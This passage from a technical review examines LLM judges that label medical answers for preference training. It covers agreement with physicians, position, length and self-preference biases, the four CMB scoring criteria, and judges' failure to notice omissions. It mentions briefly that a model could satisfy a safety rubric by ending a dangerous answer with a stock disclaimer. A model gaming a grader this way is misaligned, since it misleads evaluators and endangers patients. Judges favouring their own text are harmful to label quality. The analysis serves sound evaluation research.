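The best judge agreed with physicians about as well as another physician did. Combining judges made almost no difference, and the best panel of five reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

If the developer discards ties, an agreement rate of 88% on single answers would produce preference labels that are more than 88% accurate. Suppose a question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge marks each answer correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors. It marks both correctly in 77% of such pairs, which gives the correct label, and both incorrectly in only 1.4%, which reverses the label. In the other 21%, it gives both answers the same mark, and the developer discards the pair. About 98% of the remaining labels are correct. Discarding ties is therefore useful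 at least where a reference answer reduces the judgement to correct or incorrect. It doesn't help the judge compare two correct answers of different quality, which it often has to do with long medical advice.

Philipp and colleagues also let every rater abstain from judging an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained. A developer who uses such a judge gets a label for every pair but no indication of which ones a physician should check. The agreement figures don't reflect this problem because they exclude abstentions.

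Agreement can be higher still on detailed rubric items. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that look up patient records and question simulated patients on a physician's behalf. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each response met rubric items, such as reporting a value accurately, and its prompt included the correct information from the patient's record. It agreed with human annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 items in English and Chinese. Agreement stayed above 91% for every task, language and type of item.

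The model under test passed about 70% of its rubric items, so chance agreement would be around 58% and kappa is roughly 0.89. These annotators were trained for the task but were not physicians, which probably matters little when an item only requires comparing an answer with a record. The review by Li and colleagues reports 0.89 agreement on statements about hospital stays, which comes from a similarly narrow check.

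Model judges agree less closely with physicians on broader criteria. In *AI Consilium*, physicians scored model-written second opinions from 0 to 3, and the researchers tuned a judge model's instructions separately for each criterion to match those scores. On 30 cases not used for tuning, this reduced the judge's average error only from 0.86 to 0.78 points, which is still large on a four-level scale.

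The error also varied widely by criterion. It was 0.33 for the choice of specialists on the panel, 0.50 for the treatment plan, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final clinical conclusion, which is the part of a second opinion that a patient would care about most. Picking one of the four scores at random would give an average error of at most 1.5 points, so the judge did worse than guessing on the final conclusion. Part of that error may be a penalty for answers that the judge failed to score, and there were only 30 cases.

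The same paper mentions a comparison of five judge models by Williams and colleagues. The best model reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and using several judges as a jury improved agreement only slightly.

Aquila-Med's judge had the broader kind of task, so the 88% and 95% figures are a poor guide to its accuracy. UltraMedical's task was closer to Aquila-Med's, but the experts who upheld 79% of GPT-4's labels could see its verdicts.

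### The ceiling set by physicians' disagreement

A judge's agreement with physicians has a ceiling, because the physicians' own verdicts contain errors. Suppose that each pair has a correct label, that the judge finds it with probability $a$ and a physician with probability $q$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

A perfect judge, with $a = 1$, would agree with the physician only as often as the physician is right. At the accuracy rates estimated earlier for the ClinAlign physicians, agreement could reach only about 82% with a single physician and 91% with the majority of three.

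Solving the equation for $a$ with these two rates shows what an observed agreement rate would imply about the judge:

| Observed agreement | Judge's accuracy if the reference is one physician | Judge's accuracy if the reference is the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 62% |
| 70% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |
| 90% | Above the ceiling | 99% |

An 80% agreement rate could come from an almost flawless judge or from one that mislabels one in seven pairs, depending on who supplied the reference labels. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many physicians judged each case and how often they agreed with one another.

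The German benchmark gives a rough test of the assumption that physicians' errors are independent. If they are, and two physicians agree on 84% of answers, each should be right about 91% of the time and should agree with the majority of a large group about that often. Physicians actually agreed with the majority 88% of the time. The difference is small, but it suggests that errors cluster on hard questions, where even the majority of ten physicians is less reliable.

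When the judge makes the same mistakes as physicians, their agreement rises and could even exceed the ceiling, so the labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. Low agreement also doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a physician.

Some tasks may have no correct label. In the summarisation study, the average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets, barely better than chance, so matching an expert there is a low standard. The standard is much higher on MedQADE, where a physician agrees with nine colleagues 88% of the time. Developers who want a meaningful test of a judge could start with pairs on which several physicians independently agree, although these will mostly be the easier ones.

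A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another can still make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this in the three datasets with simpler texts, which contained 146 pairs. Two people without medical training discussed each pair and gave a joint verdict. GPT-4 agreed with these laypeople on 64% of pairs and with the experts' majority on 51%, while the experts and the laypeople agreed on 38%. When GPT-4 and the laypeople disagreed with the experts, they often chose a summary because it was more fluent or had more surface detail. The experts cared more about fidelity to the clinical facts.

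Two laypeople are a very small sample, and GPT-4 was still closer to the experts than the laypeople were. But if the pattern holds more widely, some of GPT-4's disagreements with physicians come from judging medical text as a lay reader would, and a second physician would be less likely to make those mistakes.

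## Whether order, length or authorship sways the verdict

A lay reader can mistake polish for quality. A judge model's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge wrote one of them, though none of these makes medical advice safer or more accurate.

### The order of the answers

Position bias is easy to isolate, because an experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing their wording. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 80 questions twice each, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 then compared each pair in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same for 65% of the pairs. For 30% it favoured whichever answer came first, and for 5% whichever came second.

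The cause of position bias is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suspect the training data or the left-to-right way in which these models process text. Such a model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse, so it never treats the two in quite the same way. The names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" can matter too. Renaming the assistants cut the share of pairs in which an early Claude model favoured the first answer from 75% to 11%. Renaming barely changed GPT-4's verdicts, so its bias came from the position itself.

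Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 compare ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 51% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 24% when it came second, although the prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgement. On news summaries, GPT-4 reversed a quarter of its verdicts when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapped the order. The rate depends heavily on how close the two answers are in quality:

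| Answers that GPT-4 compared | Study | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | Wang, Li and colleagues | 46% |
| Two answers from GPT-3.5 | Zheng and colleagues | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude | Zheng and colleagues | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | Zheng and colleagues | 26% |
| GPT-4's news summaries and others | Panickssery and colleagues | 25% |
| Vicuna-13B and the weaker Alpaca-13B | Wang, Li and colleagues | 5% |
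| GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B | Zheng and colleagues | 1% |

The effect of order also depends on the subject. Zheng and colleagues found that 86% of verdicts on mathematics and coding stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, but only 44% on science and 36% on the humanities did. Medical advice is probably closer to science and the humanities, since a good answer can take many forms.

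The direction of position bias can change with the prompt, so a developer can't measure it once and then correct for it. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test and the second in Wang, Li and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt. Adding three example judgements to the prompt moved GPT-3.5's preference from the first position to the second. The same examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

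Wang, Li and colleagues tried several remedies and measured how often GPT-4 then matched the majority verdict of three human annotators. With the original prompt, which asked for scores before an explanation, it matched 52.7% of the time. Asking for the explanation first raised this to 56.5%, and averaging six such judgements raised it to 60.9%. Splitting the six evenly between the two answer orders raised it to 62.5%. The annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time, although that majority included their own votes.

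The team then sent the 16 pairs with the most divided verdicts to the annotators, and agreement rose to 73.8%. Since the annotators' majority was also the standard, the new verdicts on those 16 pairs were correct by definition. The gain implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about 9 of them, compared with the 6 expected in a random sample of 16. Divided verdicts therefore help identify which pairs a physician should check, but most of the errors were in other pairs.

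Newer models may be less sensitive to order. When *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shuffled the options in 100 medical exam questions, the accuracy of four current models changed by at most four percentage points. But each question had one correct option, and GPT-4's verdicts were also fairly stable on questions with a definite answer, so we can infer little from this result about close comparisons of free text.

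The best-known figure for GPT-4 as a judge is its 85% agreement with human raters on MT-Bench, which excludes verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped. The raters, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders, counted a changed verdict as a tie, and excluded ties from both figures. This left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a human on the opening questions. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 66% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 63% of the time. A developer who labels each pair in a single order keeps the verdicts that would have changed, so the 85% figure doesn't apply to those labels.

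### How order produces wrong labels

Suppose order alone decides 20% of verdicts, always in favour of the first answer, and the other verdicts are correct. If the developer randomises the order, the better answer comes first and wins in half of the affected pairs. The other half get the wrong label, so 10% of all labels are wrong.

Judging both orders exposes every affected pair, because the winner changes when the answers swap places. Dropping those pairs removes the errors and costs a fifth of the data. For a dataset the size of Aquila-Med's free-text pairs, the options look like this, if GPT-4's answer is the better one in half of the affected pairs:

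| Procedure | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Wrong labels that favour GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9,019 | 902 | 451 |
| GPT-4's answer always first | 9,019 | 902 | 902 |
| Both orders, reversals dropped | 7,215 | 0 | 0 |

When GPT-4's answer always comes first, all 902 wrong labels favour it, so training on them rewards writing like GPT-4, and more data brings more errors of the same kind. With a random order, the errors for and against GPT-4's answers roughly cancel out, so the trained model learns little from them about whose style to copy. A fixed order could still produce fewer wrong labels than a random one if GPT-4's answers are usually better.

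A fixed order also distorts the win rate. If GPT-4's answers and the existing ones were equally good overall, GPT-4's would still win 60% of the comparisons, which is half of the 80% that the judge decides on merit plus all of the 20% it decides by order.

Swapping the order of the answers removes fewer errors when the judge's verdicts are random. If the judge picks at random on 20% of pairs and correctly on the rest, its two verdicts will agree by chance on half of the random pairs, and half of those agreed verdicts will be wrong. Discarding the pairs where the verdicts disagree removes 10% of the data, and about 5.6% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

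### The length of the answers

Length bias probably starts because longer answers often contain more useful information and people tend to prefer them. A model that learns from people's preferences can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length becomes a less reliable sign once developers train their models to win preference comparisons, because a model can add words more easily than knowledge.

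To separate length from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and placed the rephrased items before the originals. For example, an answer about how cells make proteins explained transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 9% (2 of 23).

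GPT-4 seems much less resistant to length when the extra text contains new details. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 general instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the model under test, and changed only the instruction about length. The tested model's win rate was 22.9% when asked for concise answers with all the necessary information and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

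Some of that difference may be justified, because a detailed answer can be better. The two experiments therefore give a lower and an upper estimate of length bias. GPT-4 rarely favors an answer for mere repetition, but it may well favor one for extra detail that a reader does not need. The second weakness is more relevant to medical answers, where a paragraph on how ibuprofen works adds information without making the answer safer.

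Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression. In simplified notation, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(q + \phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big) + d_x\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the general difference in quality between the two models, and $d_x$ adjusts for how hard the instruction $x$ is. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh flattens out, the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate as if both answers were equally long.

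With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the length instructions.

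Dubois and colleagues corrected win rates rather than individual labels, but they suggest that the method could help with preference training. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two answers a 60% chance of being better, the difference in length is one standard deviation, and $\phi$ is 1. The length term is then 0.76. Subtracting it from the log-odds of 0.41 leaves −0.36, or a probability of 41%, so the label switches to the shorter answer. To make this correction, the developer needs probabilities from the judge and a reliable estimate of $\phi$. Too large an estimate would penalise answers that are longer because they include a necessary warning.

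### Answers the judge wrote itself

Self-preference is the hardest of the three biases to measure, because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters gave it, and an early Claude model gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether these differences were due to self-preference.

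Panickssery and colleagues asked whether a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with another and judged which was better and, separately, which it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the other summary was human-written.

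The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own text. In another test, they labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs. On the other collection, the swap made no clear difference, so the evidence that recognition causes the preference is suggestive but incomplete.

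Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for summary quality. Some human-written summaries read like disconnected headlines, and a fair judge might well have preferred a model's version. Their best evidence of bias comes from pairs of models that judged each other. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, an unbiased GPT-3.5 with the same standards would give its own summaries 0.3. The scores that the two models in a pair gave their own summaries added up to more than 1, so each favoured itself in some of the same comparisons, where they could not both be right.

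A second explanation is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found strong self-preference in GPT-4 and linked it to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Model judges rated low-perplexity texts higher than people did, whoever had written them. A judge's own text usually has low perplexity for that judge, so it gets a higher rating even if the judge doesn't recognise it.

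Later evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference in twelve judges as a ratio, where values above 1 mean that a judge favours itself. Among the most familiar texts, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on HealthBench's medical conversations. Self-preference on HealthBench also grew with the length of the judge's own answers, so length and authorship can reinforce each other.

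Newer models don't all favour their own answers. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 did, 9 were biased against their own answers and 3 were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest preferences for its own text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. A developer choosing a judge therefore has to test that particular model.

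The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers. Panickssery and colleagues also suggest disguising authorship, for example by paraphrasing, though a paraphrase of medical advice can change its meaning. A panel of judges from several companies can balance out individual biases, but not a shared bias toward fluent machine-written text.

### What Aquila-Med's pairs can't reveal

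GPT-4 judged its own answers in Aquila-Med's free-text pairs, so biases related to order, length and authorship could all have favoured those answers, though probably more in some pairs than in others.

Length bias and self-preference were probably strongest where the existing answer was a doctor's short reply, since GPT-3.5's answers were closer to GPT-4's in length and style. GPT-3.5's answers were probably also closer in quality, so the order in which the two answers appeared was more likely to decide the verdict. Zhao and colleagues don't report repeating the comparisons with the order swapped for these labels.

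A high win rate for GPT-4's answers would not show whether the judge was biased. If GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of pairs, those answers may have been better, or the judge may have preferred familiar text. A length regression would be of limited help, because separating the effect of length from that of authorship requires comparing long and short answers by the same author, which is difficult if GPT-4's answers are nearly always the longer ones. UltraMedical's data are better suited to this analysis because eight models answered each question, although its tie rule also favoured GPT-4.

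Physicians could separate bias from quality by judging a sample of pairs in random order, without knowing who wrote each answer. Agreement alone would not be enough. Suppose they prefer GPT-4's answer in 140 of 200 pairs and the other answer in 60. Two judges could each agree with them on 80% of pairs and still behave very differently:

| Judge | Errors when physicians prefer GPT-4's answer | Errors when they prefer the other answer | Pairs won by GPT-4's answer |
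|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to authorship | 28 of 140 | 12 of 60 | 62% |
| Favours GPT-4's text | 7 of 140 | 33 of 60 | 83% |

A judge that doesn't favor GPT-4's answers might be wrong in 20% of cases whichever answer the physicians prefer. A judge that does favor them might be wrong in 5% of cases when the physicians prefer GPT-4's answer and 55% when they prefer the other one, and that difference would reveal the bias.

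The comparison would not show whether length, style or authorship caused the bias. To test these separately, a researcher could repeat it on pairs of similar length, and then rewrite some of the doctors' replies in GPT-4's style without changing the advice. If GPT-4 preferred the rewritten replies more often than the originals, style was affecting its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues point out that it is hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality, so physicians would have to confirm that the medical content was the same.

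A cheaper version of this test could use other judge models instead of physicians. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference with three other models as the independent standard of quality. If GPT-4 favours its own answers much more than those judges do, self-preference is a likely reason. If all of them favour GPT-4's answers, the answers may be better or the judges may share a bias towards that kind of text, and only physicians could determine which.

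### Judges from the same provider as the model

Afrasyab ran a crossed test of this kind on medical conversations, with four models that answered and then also served as judges. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message, so that important information was often missing. A safe reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. The table shows how often each judge considered the replies appropriate:

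| Model that replied | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 judged its own replies overconfident in 14% of cases, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three judges found them overconfident in 30% of cases on average. When Afrasyab excluded each model's own judge, GPT-5.5 fell to third place, just ahead of Gemini.

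GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models' replies, by about 5 percentage points. General leniency therefore leaves about 11 points of the 16-point gap unexplained. With only 50 replies, that remainder was not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, the association between judge and provider was significant (p = 0.04), the lowest value this test can produce because there are only 24 ways to match four judges with four models. Each provider had only one model in the study, so the result could reflect a preference for a provider's models or simply for a familiar style.

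Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter one accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges accepted between 66% and 84%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges accepted.

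If a lenient judge rates a confident guess and a careful question equally, length or order can decide which one is labeled as preferred in the data.

Many of the study's shortened messages broke off mid-word, and some were administrative requests that needed no medical caution. Afrasyab's company funded the work. The two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies, and they may have had different but defensible views on when to give advice before asking for more information.

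By contrast, Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not systematically favour their own answers. Each model answered the cases in four clinical tasks and then scored all three models' answers. The scoring criteria probably explain part of the difference. Buckley and colleagues used detailed rubrics from published physician-graded studies, which gave points for items such as the correct diagnosis or evidence for and against it. Afrasyab's judges had to decide whether a reply was cautious enough, which is much more subjective.

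The models differed too, and the two studies contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. Claude showed no self-preference in either study, and most of the self-preference Afrasyab found came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Buckley and colleagues could also have missed a small bias, since one of their four tasks had only six cases.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) also found that none of their five judges met their criterion for favouring its own model family. The judges scored feedback from two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. A modest bias could have gone unnoticed, because the criterion required a clear difference from a control judge and no dental expert had graded the feedback.

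The judges in all three studies scored one answer at a time. This rules out position bias and may weaken self-preference, because Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise their own text less well when they see it alone. GPT-4 saw both answers when it labelled Aquila-Med's pairs, so the two reassuring results may not apply to those labels.

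## Whether the four criteria measure medical quality

A judge model without these biases would still label pairs by the criteria in its prompt. If those criteria describe well-written medical text rather than good advice, a judge that applies them accurately will sometimes choose the worse answer. CMB's scales for the same four criteria are the best guide to how GPT-4 applied them when it labelled Aquila-Med's pairs.

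### Fluency and relevance

Patients need answers they can read, but most models already wrote well enough in 2023. Most of CMB's general models scored above 4.9 out of 5 for fluency. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring, ChatGPT and a medical model called DISC-MedLLM both averaged 5.00 for fluency, but ChatGPT averaged 4.15 for completeness and DISC-MedLLM only 2.71.

Fluency can't change which answer wins if both get the same fluency score. It matters more when a doctor wrote one of the answers, because a hurried reply in clipped sentences can be clear and still lose a point or two. If the scores are simply added, those points count as much as points for medical content. The scale also works against deliberately simple writing, because its middle level describes text with a limited vocabulary, and many patients need text like that.

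Fluency is a more useful criterion in languages that models write badly. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in nine languages, used GPT-5.5 to judge answers from ten models. GPT-5.5 found major fluency problems in 40% of the Swahili answers and 53% of the Zulu ones. Aquila-Med's data was in Chinese and English, and models are trained on far more text in those languages than in Swahili or Zulu.

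A fully relevant reply can still give wrong advice, such as the wrong dose of the right drug. The best reply sometimes has to depart from the question. Suppose someone asks which antacid works fastest for chest tightness that comes on when climbing stairs. A clinician would want the reply to raise the possibility of heart disease and urge prompt medical attention before mentioning antacids. But the top level of the relevance scale describes an answer "precisely targeted to the question", and a comparison of antacids fits that description better.

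### Proficiency in medicine

Proficiency is the only criterion whose scale includes correctness, and only in its top two levels. The lower three levels describe vocabulary, depth and complexity, with plain language at the lowest level.

GPT-4 could therefore reasonably give a correct answer in plain words either a 1 or a 5, the two ends of the scale, and the prompt contains no rule for choosing between them. For example, "Don't give honey to a baby under one, because it can make them dangerously ill" is correct but contains no medical terminology.

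The scale also has no level for a dangerous error. Suppose another answer recommends half a teaspoon of honey before bed for an eight-month-old's cough, and explains how honey soothes the throat and what trials in children found. All of this could be accurate for older children. The fourth level allows minor mistakes, but this mistake could kill the baby. The three levels below it don't mention mistakes, so a judge that notices the danger has to depart from the descriptions to give a very low score.

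Even the lowest proficiency score might not rank the honey answer below a correct one. If the honey answer gets 1 for proficiency and 5 on the other three scales, its total is 16. A short, correct answer with 5 for fluency and relevance and 3 for completeness and proficiency also totals 16. The criteria include no separate safety score that could break the tie.

CMB's own results give some reason to doubt that proficiency scores track medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Chinese medical examinations:

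| Model | Exam questions correct | Proficiency score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-II (34 billion parameters) | 77% | 4.53 |
| Qwen-72B | 74% | 4.55 |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 4.66 |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 4.53 |

ChatGPT got half as many exam questions right as HuatuoGPT-II but received the same proficiency score. Another version of DISC-MedLLM, trained on exam questions, did about as well on the exam as the original (41% against 40%). But its completeness score was much lower (1.89 against 2.75), and its proficiency score was lower too (3.19 against 3.51). Apparently a model can seem less proficient because its answers are less thorough, even if it knows as much.

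The exam results may exaggerate the differences in knowledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models specifically for multiple-choice questions. Advising on a case also takes different skills from passing an exam. The comparison shows that high proficiency scores can coexist with large gaps in exam knowledge, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 misjudged any answer.

### How far the four scores move together

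Across the 18 models that GPT-4 scored in CMB, average relevance and average proficiency correlate at 0.99, relevance and completeness at 0.97, and completeness and proficiency at 0.94. Only fluency is partly separate, correlating with the other three at 0.61 to 0.69. Dropping either relevance or proficiency would hardly change the ranking of the models.

Part of the reason is surely that good models do well on everything, but the wording of the scales also overlaps. The middle level of relevance mentions missing key details, and the second level of proficiency mentions a lack of in-depth detail, so a more detailed answer can gain points on three scales at once.

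A third possible reason is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that mark essays, defines the effect as correlation between a rater's scores beyond what true ability explains. CMB's averages can't show how much of the correlation comes from this effect. The human annotators' averages for 11 models correlate even more closely, at 0.95 to 1.00 between every two criteria, including fluency. The annotators may also have shown a halo effect, or the four qualities may really go together in such a mixed group of models. The criteria could diverge much more in a comparison of two competent answers to the same question.

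If GPT-4's errors also move together, adding up four scores gives much less protection than four independent checks would. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+3\rho}{4}}$$

If the errors in the four scores are independent, averaging the scores halves the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average still has 96% of the error of a single score. Nobody has measured this correlation for GPT-4's medical scores.

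One precaution is to have the judge assess each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in their main tests, following earlier research on halo effects in people and models. CMB's prompt has GPT-4 return all four scores at once. Splitting the prompt by criterion would quadruple the number of requests, which is affordable, but the criteria would still overlap in wording.

### What a complete answer has to include

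Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A reader may notice a false statement because it conflicts with something they know, but to notice a missing warning they have to think of it themselves. Similarly, a judge without a reference answer has to infer what the answer should have included.

Researchers don't agree on what completeness is. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, list eight definitions from work on medical chatbots. Some compare an answer with a reference, and one requires a reply to every question the patient asked. Under another, an answer gets the top mark for including information beyond what the reader would expect. DeLucia and colleagues themselves call an answer incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to act unsafely or get treatment too late.

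In one of their test questions, the user asks which medicines for postpartum depression they can buy. A reply limited to that question would explain which drugs need a prescription. Under the harm-based definition, it might also have to mention breastfeeding and thoughts of self-harm. If the judge rewards the amount of information, a survey of every class of antidepressant could score higher. CMB's highest level, "all information presented", fits any of these standards.

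### Do judges notice omissions?

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether judge models can tell complete answers from incomplete ones, using two datasets. For one of them, MedExpert, clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. They listed the omissions in five models' answers to each question and rated how harmful each omission was. An answer with no omissions, or only mild ones, counted as complete. By this standard, 34% of the 540 answers were incomplete.

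The other dataset consisted of 1,281 laypeople's questions from HealthBench, each with an answer that HealthBench supplies as ideal. GPT-4.1 checked these answers against the physicians' criteria, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. 77% of the answers were incomplete.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. Each used three kinds of rubric:

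- A three-point scale for omissions of great, little or no clinical significance.
- A five-point scale based on the potential for harm.
- A checklist for the particular question, written by physicians for HealthBench and by the judge model itself for MedExpert.

The table shows each judge's AUC for separating complete answers from incomplete ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset and rubric | Llama 3.3 | OpenBioLLM | GPT-5 Mini |
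|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, three-point scale | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HealthBench, five-point scale | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MedExpert, three-point scale | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| MedExpert, five-point scale | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MedExpert, checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The HealthBench checklist results are missing because the checklist used the same physicians' criteria that had produced the labels, which inflated the AUC to between 0.85 and 0.93. In all the other tests, including some with scored examples in the prompt, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

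When GPT-5 Mini used the five-point scale, only 35% of the MedExpert answers it called incomplete actually were. Since 34% of all the answers were incomplete, picking answers at random would have done almost as well. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of the dataset.

Raw agreement can hide a judge's failure to detect missing content. DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenBioLLM agreed with people about missing content 89% of the time. In their own test, which used the same kind of three-point scale, OpenBioLLM caught only about 1% of the incomplete answers. If most answers are complete, a judge that calls nearly everything complete will often agree with people.

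The judges also often gave different reasons from the clinicians. When both called an answer incomplete, their main concern was the same in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warning signs for stopping exercise and a mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both called the answer incomplete, but a model that learned from the judge's reason would add the wrong information.

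When the judge flagged an answer that the clinicians considered complete, it had usually found a gap that they considered inessential (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric). When it passed an incomplete answer, it had usually failed to identify the omission (49% to 77%). Adding scored examples and instructions to look for omissions to the prompt reduced that share from 77% to 50% on the three-point scale. But the share of omissions that the judge identified and wrongly treated as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points.

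The HealthBench labels are open to criticism because GPT-4.1 produced them, and because an answer could be labelled incomplete for lacking several minor details, which a judge looking for potential harm would be right to ignore. These problems can't explain the whole result, since the judges did even worse on MedExpert, where the labels came from clinicians' own ratings of harm. The 24.6% figure is less certain. It combines strong and weak judges, and GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. The study doesn't compare clinicians with one another, and they might often name different omissions too.

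DeLucia and colleagues tested judgements of single answers, and preference pairs may be easier to judge. If one answer warns about an interaction and the other doesn't, a judge that sees both can see the missing information. If neither does, the omission doesn't affect which is better. The AUC also understates how well a judge could compare two answers directly if the judge gives nearly every answer the same score, as OpenBioLLM did on the three-point scale. Still, a judge has to recognise that the warning matters, and the judges often dismissed omissions they had noticed.

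The study didn't include GPT-4, and GPT-5 Mini is a small model from August 2025, well behind the strongest judges of 2026. The results are therefore a reason to test a judge for omissions before training on its labels, but they don't give an error rate for Aquila-Med's labels.

### Prompts that put accuracy and safety first

Later Chinese medical projects changed the criteria. In *DPF-CM*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 compare two answers on accuracy, safety, fluency and conciseness, in that order of importance. If two criteria conflict, the more important one decides, so good writing can't make up for a medical error that the judge has noticed. It can when a program adds up four equally weighted scores. Conciseness also replaced completeness, so an omission counts only if the judge treats it as inaccurate or unsafe.

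The prompt defines safety as keeping to laws, ethics and professional standards, which is narrower than protecting the patient. Another prompt in the same paper, which the team used to select training data, has a better definition that includes refusing to give advice that may cause harm and admitting a lack of knowledge. Other teams define safety differently. Li and colleagues describe a rubric that covers harmful advice, but also disclaimers and recommendations to see a professional. A model could satisfy the last two by ending a dangerous answer with a stock sentence.

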